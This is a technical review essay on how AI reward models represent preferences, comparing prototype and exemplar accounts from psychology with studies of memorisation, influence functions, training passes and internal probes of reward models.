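A developer who builds prototypes or ideal points into a reward model knows how it represents its goal. For an ordinary reward model, the easiest evidence to collect is its scores. Psychologists have long relied on similar evidence, inferring people's representations from their judgements. They have found that very different representations can produce the same judgements, and that telling them apart takes carefully chosen examples.

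### Why the two accounts predict similar judgements

Both accounts predict that typical cases score higher. A robin resembles both the average bird and most of the individual birds that people remember, so people rating robins as typical doesn't favour either account. Hintzman (1986), in *"Schema Abstraction" in a Multiple-Trace Memory Model*, simulated a memory that stores a separate trace of every experience and no summaries. A cue activates all the traces at once, each according to its similarity to the cue, and the memory returns their combined content. When the cue was only a category's name, the simulation returned a prototype, which it computed from the individual traces at retrieval.

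Zubek and Kuncheva (2018) argue in *Learning from Exemplars and Prototypes in Machine Learning and Psychology* that the only technical difference between prototype and exemplar theories is how many points stand for a category. Exemplar theorists have objected that a single point leaves out how much the members vary. For example, watermelons vary in size more than basketballs do, so a sphere halfway between their typical sizes is more likely to be a watermelon. An exemplar model gets this right because some of the remembered watermelons are about that size. But a prototype model can also get it right if it stores the spread of each category along with the average.

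Changing the similarity rule can make the imitation exact. Suppose people have approved a great many placements of a box, normally distributed around a mark at $\mu$ with a standard deviation of 3 cm. An exemplar model compares a new position $x$ with every approved placement $m$, using a bell-shaped similarity curve with a standard deviation of 4 cm. Because variances add and $3^2 + 4^2 = 5^2$, the average similarity is

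$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_m \exp\Big[-\frac{(x-m)^2}{2\cdot 4^2}\Big] \approx 0.8\,\exp\Big[-\frac{(x-\mu)^2}{2\cdot 5^2}\Big]$$

The right-hand side is a prototype model with a wider similarity curve. The factor of 0.8 cancels when we compare two positions, so the two models always make the same choices, and no set of test questions could tell them apart. The models were easy to tell apart on the shelf with approved placements at 0, 1, 9 and 10 cm only because those placements left a gap around their average.

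Ashby and Alfonso-Reese gave the general version in *Categorization as probability density estimation* (1995), the source of the parallel between exemplar models and kernel density estimation. A method is consistent if its estimate approaches the true distribution as data accumulate. With enough data, a consistent method will largely agree with a classifier that knows the true distribution. So if a category has the shape that a prototype model assumes, the prototype and exemplar models end up giving nearly the same answers, and more training makes them harder to tell apart.

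Barsalou argued in 1990 that exemplar memory and abstraction are indistinguishable in principle, because a theorist can offset any change in what the mind stores by changing how the mind uses it. *A Neural Interpretation of Exemplar Theory* (Ashby and Rosedahl, 2017) describes one such case, a model of the brain with an array of sensory units, each tuned to one stimulus and responding more weakly to similar ones. Learning changes only the strength of the connections between these units and the units for each category. Each connection strength becomes a weighted sum of past activations, which has the same effect as adding up similarities to remembered examples. The model therefore makes exactly the same quantitative predictions as exemplar theory without creating a new memory for any example. A reward model also learns by adjusting connections, so even a perfect fit to the exemplar formula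 would describe how it scores outcomes without showing that it keeps a record of individual examples.

Accuracy is an especially poor guide to which representation a model uses. In *End-to-end Deep Prototype and Exemplar Models for Predicting Human Behavior*, Singh, Peterson and colleagues (2020) built image classifiers with one learned centre per category (a prototype model), several centres (an intermediate model), or as many centres as training images (an exemplar model). With one type of network, average accuracy was 92.3% for prototypes, 92.5% for the best intermediate model, 92.1% for exemplars and 92.3% for the ordinary network. They also compared the classifiers' uncertainty about each image with the spread of answers from about 50 people. The error was 0.78 for the ordinary network, 0.55 for prototypes, 0.57 for exemplars and 0.45 for the intermediate model, which matched people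 best with about 10 centres per category. Graded scores therefore distinguished the models better than accuracy did, but they still barely separated prototypes from exemplars.

### Memorisers that seem to learn abstractions first

Researchers can also watch a model during training to see whether it forms general categories before it learns individual cases. Earlier in 2026, Jian and Manning did this with GPT-2 small, an old language model, by tracking which words it predicted after various verbs. Verbs such as "give" and "sell" belong to one class, and "go" and "walk" to another. The model's predictions began to distinguish the classes about 50 training steps before they began to distinguish verbs within a class. A simple word-counting program learned these distinctions in the opposite order, and Jian and Manning concluded that the language model is biased towards learning abstractions first.

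Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, applied the same criteria to learners that cannot form abstractions. They simulated 71 verbs in two classes, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words. Each verb had 50 preferred next words, some shared with all the other verbs, some with its class, and some (almost) unique to it. The learners estimated each verb's distribution from that verb's data alone and had no representation of the classes.

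One learner had no noise at all. Its estimate for each verb moved smoothly from a uniform distribution, in which every word is equally likely, to the verb's true distribution $P_v$:

$$\hat P_v = (1-\alpha)\cdot\text{uniform} + \alpha P_v$$

where $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1 as learning proceeds. Houghton and Kapatsinski ran 5,400 simulations, covering 108 combinations of settings. In 85% of them, the learner appeared to learn the classes before the individual verbs. The order was reversed in 12%, and the criteria detected neither kind of learning in the other 3%. The exceptions were mostly runs in which the classes differed little and the verbs varied a lot.

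The result comes from a mismatch between the two criteria. The researchers detected classes with a rank test, which checks whether a verb is consistently further from verbs of the other class than from verbs of its own. They counted individual verbs as detected once the average distance within a class passed a fixed threshold. Near the start of learning, all the distances between verbs grow roughly in proportion to $\alpha^2$, so their ranking hardly changes. The rank test can detect the classes while every distance is still tiny, but the average distance takes longer to reach the threshold.

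A second learner saw actual words one at a time, and a parameter $k$ set how strongly it held on to its initial uniform estimate. After $n$ observations of a verb, it gave word $t$ the probability

$$\hat P_v(t) = \frac{\text{count}(t) + k}{n + 1000k}$$

With $k = 0.001$, a single observation raises a word's probability from 0.001 to 0.50, so two verbs from the same class look completely different as soon as their first words differ. With $k = 1$, the same observation raises the probability only to 0.002, so the effect of words shared within a class has time to accumulate. When $k$ was 0.1 or less, individual verbs separated first in at least 98% of runs. At $k = 0.5$, verbs and classes separated first about equally often, and at $k = 1$, classes separated first in 70% of runs and individual verbs in 17%. The order depended on how much a single observation changed the learner's probabilities,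 although the learner only memorised at every setting.

The learning rate and the penalty on large weights both affect how much one comparison can change a reward model's scores. If the scores separated good answers from bad ones earlier in training than they separated good answers from each other, the cause could as easily be a low learning rate as a prototype.

Houghton and Kapatsinski claim only that this evidence isn't enough to decide whether language models are memorisers. They also doubt that the distinction is well defined for distributed representations, in which many numbers jointly encode each item. Part of what makes "give" distinctive is what it shares with "sell", so learning about "give" already involves learning about its class. This is a serious problem for anyone looking for a separate store of exemplars inside a network. It is less serious for questions about scores, because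 we can still ask whether deleting one training example changes the scores of all outcomes or only of similar ones.

### Progress and conflict in research on people

Smith and Minda argued in *Prototypes in the Mist* (1998) that earlier experiments had unintentionally favoured exemplars. The categories typically had about four members each and were hard to tell apart, and researchers fitted their models only to people's responses after long training. People who see the same few items repeatedly may simply memorise them.

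Smith and Minda tracked learning from the start and used larger, more distinct categories. The items were nonsense words such as "gafuzi" and "wysero", with each letter as a feature. In one design, a category contained a prototype, five words that differed from it by one letter, and an exception that shared five of its six letters with the other category's prototype. Somebody who relies on prototypes will put the exception in the wrong category, so a correct answer is evidence that the person knows something about that particular word. With these categories, the prototype model fitted people's answers better early in learning, and the exemplar model fitted them better later. With smaller, less distinct categories, the exemplar model did better even early in learning.

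*Representational Shifts During Category Learning* (Vanpaemel and Navarro, 2007) reanalysed two of these experiments and added models that group a category's members into clusters. Every model had the same number of adjustable parameters, so none could fit better just by having more of them. For the larger categories, the prototype model fitted best in the first two of ten segments of training. In the last segment, the best model used 12 clusters for 14 words, almost one per word. The change in between was steady, but it had looked like a jump when only the prototype and exemplar models were compared.

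The early stage of learning may not involve prototypes. Johansen and Palmeri (2002), in *Are there representational shifts during category learning?*, found that people first relied on single features, as if following a simple rule, and only later generalised as an exemplar model would. A comparison of only prototype and exemplar models will favour one of them even if the learner is using a rule.

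Brain scans can help distinguish prototype from exemplar models when behaviour can't, but the results conflict. Mack, Preston and Love (2013), in *Decoding the Brain's Algorithm for Categorization from Its Neural Implementation*, scanned 20 people who had learned two categories of objects. The two models fitted people's answers almost equally well. Both models predict answers from relative similarity, so their predictions can match even when their total similarities differ. Mack and colleagues therefore computed the total similarity between each object and everything the model had stored, and tested how well patterns of brain activity predicted it. Activity matched the exemplar model better in 13 people and the prototype model better in one, with no difference in the other six. In simulations where the researchers knew which model was correct, the method identified it.

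In 2018, Bowman and Zeithamova found the opposite: the prototype model fit both behaviour and brain data better. The categories may explain part of the disagreement. Mack and colleagues used a classic set of five training items in one category and four in the other. Zubek and Kuncheva report that this set has been used in more than 30 experiments and is notoriously hard to learn. In one of those experiments, only 36 of 96 participants managed to classify all nine items without a mistake within 32 attempts. Bowman and Zeithamova's training items were relatively close to their prototypes, which makes averaging more useful.

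The 2020 study by Bowman and colleagues found signs of both prototypes and exemplars during learning. All the training animals differed from their prototype by two of eight features, so the researchers could compare them with new animals at the same distance. A pure prototype model predicts equal accuracy on both. In tests during learning, people classified 83% of the training animals correctly and 77% of the new ones, a difference that an exemplar model would predict. They were also more accurate the closer an animal was to the prototype. In the first half of learning, the two models fitted 66% of participants about equally well. By the final test, the advantage of the training animals was no longer statistically significant. This shift towards prototypes is the reverse of the one Smith and Minda found, so the direction of change seems to depend on the task.

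### Rules, exemplars and neural networks

Tests on neural networks have mostly compared exemplars with rules. *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2022) explains its test with coloured shapes. A learner sees a green diamond called a "dax" and a purple circle called a "fep", then has to name a green circle. Either colour or shape could decide the name. Next, the learner also sees a purple diamond called a "fep". Diamonds now have both names, so a learner looking for the simplest rule should conclude that colour decides the name and call the green circle a "dax". A learner that compares the green circle with individual examples should remain undecided, because the purple diamond shares neither its colour nor its shape.

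Dasgupta and colleagues measured how much accuracy falls when an irrelevant feature appears in only one of the categories. They trained a small network to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. When no training review contained the word "film", the network correctly classified 84% of the test reviews that contained it. When "film" appeared in half of the training reviews of the opposite sentiment, accuracy fell to 30.1%. A rule based only on sentiment would have worked equally well in both cases. Image classifiers showed a similar effect. A network trained to recognise men correctly identified 75% of blond men when its training set contained no blond people, but only 60% when it contained blond women.

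If reward models behave this way, a phrase that appears only in rejected answers could lower the score of a good answer that contains it. But the test distinguishes a strict colour rule from prototypes and exemplars much better than it distinguishes prototypes from exemplars. Suppose that each mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.2, and that the "dax" appears twice as often as each "fep", to balance the categories. The exemplar formula then gives the green circle a 63% chance of being a "dax". The prototype formula gives it 69%, because the average "fep" is purple and halfway between a diamond and a circle. A strict colour rule would give 100%.

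In *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) gave a version of the test to transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. Small transformers that learned artificial categories through training, which changes their weights, generalised entirely by rule. Similar models that saw the examples in their input, with their weights fixed, generalised by exemplar. When larger language models learned from their input, one with 70 billion parameters was partly rule-based, while one with a billion was almost purely exemplar-based. These models are old and current ones may differ, but the results suggest that a reward model trained on preference pairs could generalise differently from a chatbot that judges answers with a few examples in its prompt. The results also conflict with Dasgupta and colleagues' finding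 that networks trained in the ordinary way lean towards exemplars. The two studies used different networks and very different data, so we can't assume that either result holds for reward models.

A later study, *Human-like Category Learning by Injecting Ecological Priors from Large Language Models* (Jagadish, Coda-Forno and colleagues, 2024), fitted both prototype and exemplar models to a network's choices. The researchers trained a small transformer on thousands of classification tasks generated by the language model Claude 2, such as judging whether food is healthy from its sodium, fat and protein. They then froze its weights, so that it could learn only from the examples in its input, and gave it Smith and Minda's task. Its choices became more exemplar-like as the examples accumulated. The exemplar model fitted them better from the second block of trials, whereas the prototype model had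 fitted people's choices better for the first five blocks. For a transformer of the same design trained on artificial tasks in which a weighted sum of features separates the categories, the two models fitted about equally well throughout. What the network had learned before the task therefore affected which model fitted its choices. Most preference models also start from a pretrained language model, so their generalisation may partly reflect that earlier training.

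### Four tests for a reward model

No published study seems to have fitted both accounts to a reward model's scores. Such a study would have advantages over research on people, because researchers can choose every training example, query the model millions of times without it learning from the questions, and retrain it with one example missing. They could also follow Vanpaemel and Navarro in fitting models with anything from one cluster to one per example, and test their predictions on outcomes left out of the fitting.

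The version of the shelf with a fifth approved placement at 20 cm, where the average is 8 cm, can illustrate four tests.

| Test | Scores compared | Prototype model | Exemplar model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen average | New placement at 8 cm; approved placement at 9 cm | 1; 0.37 | 0.50; 1.37 |
| Equal distance from the average | Approved placement at 9 cm; new placement at 7 cm | 0.37; 0.37 | 1.37; 0.19 |
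| Isolated example | 10 cm; 15 cm; 20 cm | 0.14; 0.0009; 0.000006 | 1.37; 0.016; 1.0 |
| Retraining without the placement at 20 cm | Score at 20 cm, before; after | 0.000006; 0.0000003 | 1.0; 0.00006 |
| | Score at 5 cm, before; after | 0.05; 1 | 0.05; 0.05 |

Posner and Keele's experiments with dot patterns included the first test. A low score for the average case is good evidence against a single prototype, but a high score is weak evidence for one, because exemplar models also score the average highly when similarity falls slowly with distance. Researchers also have to decide what to average. A robot can place a box at the average position, but nobody can write the average of a thousand chatbot answers. Feeding the average of their last-layer features into the reward head doesn't help. If the head is linear, then

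$$w\cdot\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \phi(y_i)\Big) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i w\cdot\phi(y_i)$$

so the average features always receive the average score, whatever the model has learned. For text, researchers would have to find real answers close to the average, preferably using features from another network.

Comparing trained and untrained cases at the same distance from the average is easier, because developers can set aside a random part of the data before training. For a preference model, they can compare the chosen response's lead over the rejected one. Training pairs will almost always have some advantage, because each pair adds $p_i\|d_i\|^2/\lambda$ to its own lead in the equation for $w$ in the previous section. Even a model close to the averaging end will therefore give its training pairs slightly larger leads. A more informative test is whether untrained cases that closely resemble a training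 example share its advantage, as they would in an exemplar model.

For the test with an isolated example, researchers need a success unlike all the others, which they can find in the data or add themselves. They then have the model score a series of variations that differ from it more and more. An exemplar model's scores peak at the example and fall on every side, as they do at 20 cm in the table, while a prototype model's scores continue to fall with distance from the average. A cluster model could produce the same peak by giving the example its own cluster. The model might also have learned during pretraining that outcomes of this kind are good, in which case the peak could appear even without the example.

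Retraining without the isolated example can rule out pretraining as the source of the peak, because a peak that comes from pretraining will survive the deletion. It also shows how far the example's influence extends. In the table, deleting the placement at 20 cm removes the exemplar model's peak there and leaves its score at 5 cm unchanged. In the prototype model, the deletion moves the average from 8 cm to 5 cm and makes the score at 5 cm 20 times higher. The test takes a lot of compute because training runs can differ by chance, so researchers need several with the example and several without it. They also have to delete any near-copies of the example, which could preserve the peak.

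## Do reward models remember individual training comparisons?

Retraining a reward model without an example shows how much the model's scores depended on it. Researchers have now applied this test to whole datasets of preference pairs, using a measure called counterfactual memorisation. For each pair $i$, it is the average probability that a model gives to the annotator's choice after training on the pair, minus the average after training without it:

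$$\text{CM}_i = E\big[P(y_i^+ \succ y_i^-)\mid i \text{ in training}\big] - E\big[P(y_i^+ \succ y_i^-)\mid i \text{ held out}\big]$$

In nine of the ten preference pairs from the section on training methods, the annotator chose the more detailed answer. In the tenth, the annotator chose the less detailed but more accurate one. With a weak penalty on large weights ($\lambda = 0.01$), the model gives the right order of the tenth pair a probability of 0.94 if it trained on that pair and 0.04 if it didn't, so the pair's counterfactual memorisation is 0.90. For each of the other nine pairs it is below 0.001, because eight identical pairs remain when one is removed. With a stronger penalty ($\lambda = 1$), training on the tenth pair raises its probability only from 0.22 to 0.38. The model ranks the pair wrongly either way, so a measure based on accuracy would not detect this memorisation.

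The computer scientist Vitaly Feldman argued in 2020 that accurate learning may require memorisation, because many kinds of data include a long tail of rare cases. Suppose a fifth of all requests to a chatbot belong to 20,000 rare kinds, each making up one request in 100,000, and knowing what makes a good answer to one kind doesn't help with the others. In a dataset of 100,000 comparisons, about 7,400 of these kinds will appear exactly once, and they will make up 7.4% of future requests. If the model's general tendencies are no better than chance on these kinds, learning each one from its single example could raise overall accuracy by up to 3.7 percentage points.

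The learner will also memorise some mislabelled comparisons. The gain from memorising depends on whether it applies what it remembers to similar requests, as an exemplar model would. If it used a stored comparison only when the identical one came up again, it would gain almost nothing.

### What preference models memorise

In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) measured counterfactual memorisation on two datasets. For PRISM, about 1,400 people from 38 countries talked with chatbots and rated the responses from 1 to 100, which produced 57,900 preference pairs. The opening responses came from 21 language models. The other dataset, Community Alignment, has 137,000 pairs from 770 English-speaking users, who picked the best of four responses by a single language model.

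The researchers built their reward models on Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model with about a billion parameters. For each dataset, they trained 25 reward models, each on a different subset of the data. Every pair appeared in 20 subsets and was missing from the other five.

They left out whole users at a time, which keeps most near-copies of a held-out pair out of the training data. (A PRISM user who rates four responses creates up to six pairs from those responses.) But the measure then includes whatever a model learned about a user from that user's other comparisons. Memorisation varied much more among one user's pairs than between users, so learning about individual users probably isn't the main source of the differences.

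Verhoeven and colleagues then plotted the pairs in each dataset, with a pair's probability after training on it on the horizontal axis and its held-out probability on the vertical axis. Most pairs lie near the top right corner, where the model agrees with the annotator whether or not it was trained on the pair. The great majority also lie below the diagonal, so training on a pair usually helped at least a little. Few pairs lie near the bottom right corner, where the model gets the order right only if it was trained on the pair.

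To find out which pairs depend on memory, the researchers described each response by 84 features, such as its length, its emotional tone and whether it refused the request. They then trained a small network to predict a pair's place on the map from these features and information about the users and language models. These inputs explained 39% of the variation in counterfactual memorisation in PRISM and about a third in Community Alignment.

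One strong predictor of memorisation was the user's margin, the gap between the ratings of the chosen and rejected responses. In PRISM, a larger margin was associated with a much higher probability after training on the pair, but made almost no difference to held-out pairs except at the extremes. Verhoeven and colleagues call this a misallocation of memory. They think an ideal reward model would handle obvious cases by general rules and memorise difficult ones.

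I'm less sure that the memory is wasted.

These pairs were obvious to the people who rated them, but the models did little better on them than on other pairs when they were held out. A strong preference that the model's general tendencies fail to predict may be worth remembering, while many close calls, such as a rating of 61 against 60, could be little more than noise.

The loss function may also explain part of the PRISM result, because it included the user's margin. The developers of Llama 2, whose recipe Verhoeven and colleagues followed, reported that a margin term improves performance on clearly different responses and worsens it on similar ones. But this can't be the whole explanation, because margin was still the strongest predictor of memorisation on Community Alignment, which has no ratings to put in the loss. There the researchers estimated margins from how much different users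 agreed about the same responses.

Some of what the reward models remembered reflected how the datasets were made. In PRISM, the best predictor was which language model had written each response. The reward models favoured the language models that users generally liked, presumably by recognising their style. When a user preferred a response from an unpopular model, the reward models did moderately worse if they had trained on the pair and much worse if they hadn't. They had learned to prefer certain language models in general and memorised cases that went against this preference.

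In Community Alignment, memorisation was high for users with at most a secondary education. Their English and topics were much like everyone else's, but nearly all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the reward models memorised this trait. However, most of the group should have remained in the training data whenever some of its members were held out, so a rule about the group would have helped predict the held-out members' choices too. The high memorisation therefore seems to come from the models remembering individual people's choices.

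Length and compliance followed the same pattern as the choice of writer. The reward models tended to score longer, more complex responses higher, along with those that did what the user asked. These features affected scores on held-out pairs more than on training pairs. Training on the pair mattered much more when the annotator had chosen the shorter response or a refusal. The same was true when users chose a response that accepted their framing of an issue without question, which suggests that the models did not reward this form of flattery by default.

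A second analysis looked for differences between regions of the map using a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites features as a few active components. In PRISM, pairs that models got right whether or not they had trained on them tended to have long, neutral, compliant chosen responses. Pairs that models got right only after training on them tended to have brief chosen responses, sometimes a single word. Pairs with middling probabilities often involved political controversies, on which users may disagree.

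This evidence is tentative. The component for brief responses was active in nearly every pair, and its values correlated at only 0.41 with a language model's judgements of whether the description applied. In Community Alignment, where one language model wrote everything, the regions were hard to tell apart.

With only five held-out runs per pair, the study's estimates are noisy, and the features may accompany memorisation without causing it. A smaller experiment on PRISM with a three-billion-parameter model gave strongly correlated results and slightly more memorisation, but the researchers draw no conclusions about models above ten billion parameters. They trained for three passes through the data, although one pass gave the best held-out accuracy. A developer who stops earlier should therefore expect less memorisation.

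### A general tendency with exceptions

The simplest reading of these results is that a preference model learns a few general tendencies and stores exceptions to them. Smith and Minda's categories of nonsense words, each with one exception, had a similar structure. A pure prototype model fits the results badly because one comparison out of 57,900 hardly moves the average, so training on it should hardly change the probability the model assigns to it.

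But a pure exemplar model can produce both the tendency and the exceptions. Suppose it compares a new pair with 25 stored ones, each with a similarity of 0.1, and the longer answer won in 20 of them. If the annotator chose the shorter answer in the new pair, the ratio rule gives that choice a probability of 0.5/2.5, or 0.20. Storing the pair itself adds a similarity of 1 and raises the probability to 1.5/3.5, or 0.43. If the annotator chose the longer answer instead, storing the pair raises the probability of that choice only from 0.80 to 0.86. The exception therefore shows far more memorisation, even though the model treats every comparison alike and has no separate rule about length.

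The results don't establish an exemplar model either, because counterfactual memorisation measures only how training on a pair affects the model's performance on that same pair. A large network might raise its score for one particular brief answer and still penalise all the others. Verhoeven and colleagues did not test whether memorising a pair also improves performance on similar new pairs, as it would in an exemplar model.

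### How many comparisons carry a judgement?

Influence functions estimate how one training example affects other judgements, without retraining the model. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, applied them to preference models. The method asks how fast the loss on a set of validation pairs would change if training pair $i$ counted slightly more:

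$$I(i) = -\nabla L_{\text{val}}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_i$$

Here $\nabla \ell_i$ is the gradient of the loss on the training pair, $\nabla L_{\text{val}}$ is the gradient of the validation loss, and $H$ describes how the training loss curves around the trained weights. A positive value means that giving the pair more weight would raise the validation loss.

For a linear reward head on fixed features, the influence of training pair $i$ on the loss for a single new pair $j$ becomes

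$$I(i,j) = -\,p_i\,p_j\; d_j^{\top} H^{-1} d_i$$

where $d$ is again the difference in features within a pair and $p$ the probability of the wrong order. As with representer points, a training pair helps most with new pairs that resemble it, and more so if the model still fits it badly. Influence functions also take the curvature of the loss into account.

Min and colleagues trained a reward model on 15,000 comparisons of chatbot answers, after flipping 6.56% of the labels to favour longer answers. They then used influence to search for the flipped comparisons, with a validation set in which annotators had preferred the shorter answer. Given one flipped and one untouched comparison, influence ranked the flipped one as more harmful 80% of the time. A method based on distance to the nearest validation comparisons in the network's features did so only 58% of the time.

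The method also found errors in the original labels. Of the 100 pairs it rated most harmful, human checkers judged 47 to be mislabelled, compared with 13 of 100 random pairs.

Changing relatively few labels could shift the model's general tendency. Reversing the labels of the most harmful 9.84% of pairs, about 1,500 comparisons, raised accuracy from 50% to 64% where annotators had preferred the shorter answer, but lowered it from 45% to 38% where they had preferred the longer one. Overall accuracy, weighted by the size of the two sets, rose only from about 47% to 49%, which is no better than guessing. The new labels mainly made the model favour shorter answers.

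Deleting pairs shows more directly how widely influence is spread. In *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025) trained a small reward model on about 8,500 pairs of short summaries. Removing the 30% of pairs with the most helpful influence-function scores reduced accuracy to about 56%. When they instead used gradient similarity, a simpler measure, to choose the 30%, accuracy fell to chance. Removing the most harmful 10% raised accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The model scored the summaries without access to the original posts, so what it learned about quality may have been unusually fragile.

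These results suggest that influence is uneven but spread over hundreds or thousands of comparisons. Harmful influence may be more concentrated. *Influence Functions for Efficient Data Selection in Reasoning* (2025) found that, in language models trained to reason, a few outliers dominated the examples that contributed to wrong answers.

However, all three studies averaged influence over many validation cases. Even if each judgement depended on only a few training comparisons, the average would look widely spread if those comparisons differed from one judgement to the next. Researchers would have to calculate influence for one new pair at a time to tell the difference. A prototype model should show small contributions from many comparisons, while an exemplar model should show large contributions from a few similar ones.

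### Training on the same comparisons again

Training on a comparison more than once gives a model more opportunity to memorise it. When Verhoeven and colleagues trained on PRISM, the training loss dropped sharply at the start of each new pass. The network had barely changed between the last batch of one pass and the first batch of the next, so the most likely explanation is that it had memorised the pairs. Between the first pass and the third, held-out accuracy fell only from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on Community Alignment.

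Repeated training on the same comparisons has had different effects in different studies. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes training a reward model for only one pass through the data, because further passes quickly led to overfitting and clearly worsened the validation loss. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), held-out accuracy did not fall significantly even after five passes.

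A reward model's loss on new pairs can rise while its accuracy stays the same, because only loss depends on the model's confidence. Suppose a model ranks 70% of new pairs correctly, and the higher-scoring response always leads by 1 point. Its average loss is 0.61. If further training doubles every lead, accuracy stays at 70% but the loss rises to 0.73, above the 0.69 that a model would get by scoring all responses equally.

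*Command A* (2025), a report on a language model from the company Cohere, gives the most dramatic account. It says that reward models tend to memorise heavily, "causing catastrophic collapse in performance on a second epoch" (a second pass through the data), but gives no figures for the collapse. The developers instead trained their reward model for one epoch on about 4 million lower-quality comparisons, which an ensemble of reward models had relabelled, and then on about 350,000 better ones at a much lower learning rate.

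Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, found that a second pass can help. They trained 120 reward models and tested them on a benchmark that mostly asks a model to pick the one correct response out of four. Of the 18 best models for different combinations of starting model and data, eight had trained for two passes. The learning rate, which sets how far each batch of examples moves the weights, made a large difference. These are the average scores for one starting model and one dataset:

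| Learning rate | One pass | Two passes | Three passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.0 |
| 0.000003 | 60.0 | 63.5 | 61.9 |
| 0.00002 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 49.8 |

At the two lower rates, the second pass added about 3 points. At the highest rate, every pass after the first made the results worse. Malik and colleagues list two runs with identical settings that differ by 0.9 points, so these changes are probably not just chance, but a 0.3-point gain with a different starting model could be chance.

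The learning rate may also explain part of the conflict with *Command A*, whose first stage used a peak rate of 0.00004, twice the highest in the table. But the data and batch sizes also differed, and nobody seems to have varied these factors one at a time.

The harm from extra training passes also depends on how developers use the reward model's scores. Malik and colleagues used some of their reward models to select the best of 16 responses and train a language model by reinforcement learning. At the highest learning rate, going from one pass to three lowered the average result from 51.5 to 48.0 for selection, but only from 60.7 to 60.2 for reinforcement learning.

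## What have probes of reward models' internal activations found?

Researchers have examined reward models' activations, the numbers that each layer computes on the way to the score. They have found components that affect the scores of many different responses, and have changed scores by editing some of them. But they have not tested whether a response scores well because its activations are close to the average for good answers or close to those of particular memorised answers.

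### What each method can show

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's features while the network stays fixed. If a probe can separate harmful answers from harmless ones, the features contain information about harm, but the reward head may not use it to compute the score. Suppose a response has two features, harm and length, and the head gives them weights of 0 and 1. A probe can detect harm perfectly from the first feature, even though that feature has no effect on the score.

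Even networks not trained as reward models contain information about preferences. In *DiT-Reward* (2026), probes on an image generator with frozen weights predicted people's preferences between images. Their accuracy rose from 58.7% at the first layer to 72.0% at layer 24.

A successful probe also doesn't show how a network represents its examples. A goal classifier for the shelf could have seven units, each active near one of the four approved or three rejected placements. This classifier would be an exemplar model, and a probe that adds the activations of the first four units and subtracts those of the other three would separate successes from failures well. A linear probe could work just as well on a prototype model, which might compute only the distances to the average approved and average rejected placements in a learned feature space.

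A sparse autoencoder breaks activations into components drawn from a dictionary of thousands. Researchers label each component, for example as "harmful advice", after reading the texts that activate it most strongly. The components are recurring patterns in the activations, not stored cases. *BiasReducer* (2026) points out that the decomposition alone doesn't determine which component represents which attribute, so labelling them takes extra evidence. Its method uses longer and shorter rewrites of the same response to identify the direction that represents greater length.

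A plausible label can misdescribe what a component does. In *ScopeSAE* (2026), researchers amplified components that seemed to favour helpful answers in a standard sparse autoencoder, but a judge model preferred the altered response only 26% of the time.

To find out whether a network uses a piece of information, researchers have to change that information and see how the output changes. In activation patching, they run a reward model on the chosen response, replace one part's activations with those from the rejected response, and measure how much the score changes. They can also set the part's activations to zero (ablation) or add to them (steering). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, treats the components of a sparse autoencoder as candidates until tests like these confirm their effect.

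### Probes for six kinds of preference

Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, built a benchmark called MRMBench from six probing tasks: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For each task, they trained a linear classifier on a reward model's last-layer features, using about 10,000 to 15,000 labelled responses, and tested it on about 1,000 others. The best of the reward models in their main comparison, GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B, averaged 79.6% when each task had two labels and 67.0% when it had three. The chat model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which served as a baseline, averaged 75.2% and 62.0%. (The paper is inconsistent about whether the baselines had any preference training.)

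Some of these accuracies are weak evidence because the labels were unbalanced. In the two-label version of the complexity task, 87% of the training responses were labeled "basic", so a probe could score well by always guessing that label. The probes for five of the 16 models scored exactly 90.9% on this task, which suggests that they may have done this. The harmlessness labels were nearly balanced, and accuracy ranged from 54.5%, not far above chance, to 90.9%. Reward models therefore seem to differ a lot in how easily a probe can detect harm from their features.

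Huo and colleagues also trained ten reward models on 50,000 to 400,000 preference pairs and used each to train a chatbot. On every dimension, the probe's accuracy correlated at more than 0.8 with the chatbot's performance. The correlation makes the benchmark useful for choosing a reward model, but it isn't evidence that the scores depend on what the probes detect, because more training data could improve both the features and the scores.

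A second analysis in the same paper comes closer to the question of prototypes. For each dimension, Huo and colleagues grouped validation responses by label and represented each group by the centre of its features, which they call a prototype. They then measured the distance from a new response's features $h$ to each centre $c$:

$$d(h,c) = \|h-c\|$$

They infer that a response's score relies more on harmlessness if the response lies close to the harmlessness centres. This doesn't follow, because the distance is calculated without using the reward head. Moving $h$ at right angles to the head's weights can bring it closer to a centre without changing the score.

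The distances did help to identify scores that deserve less trust. While training a chatbot by reinforcement learning, Huo and colleagues discarded any response that was too far from all the centres. The resulting chatbot won 62.5% of comparisons with the model they had started from, against 57.3% for ordinary training and 54.3% when they discarded the same number of responses at random. In follow-up tests, they varied the number of centres per dimension:

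| Centres per dimension | Win rate |
|---|---|
| No filter | 57.4% |
| 1 | 63.0% |
| 2 | 63.5% |
| 3 | 62.1% |
| 4 | 61.0% |
| 5 | 59.2% |

A single centre, which ignores the labels, worked almost as well as two. The filter therefore seems to detect unusual responses more than it detects which preference a score relies on. Averages predicted where the reward model was reliable, but that doesn't mean the model computes its scores from them. Huo and colleagues took the centres from the benchmark's data, not from the model's own training examples, and didn't compare distance to a centre with distance to the nearest individual example. They think more centres did worse because each had fewer responses to average.

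### Tracing the score through the network

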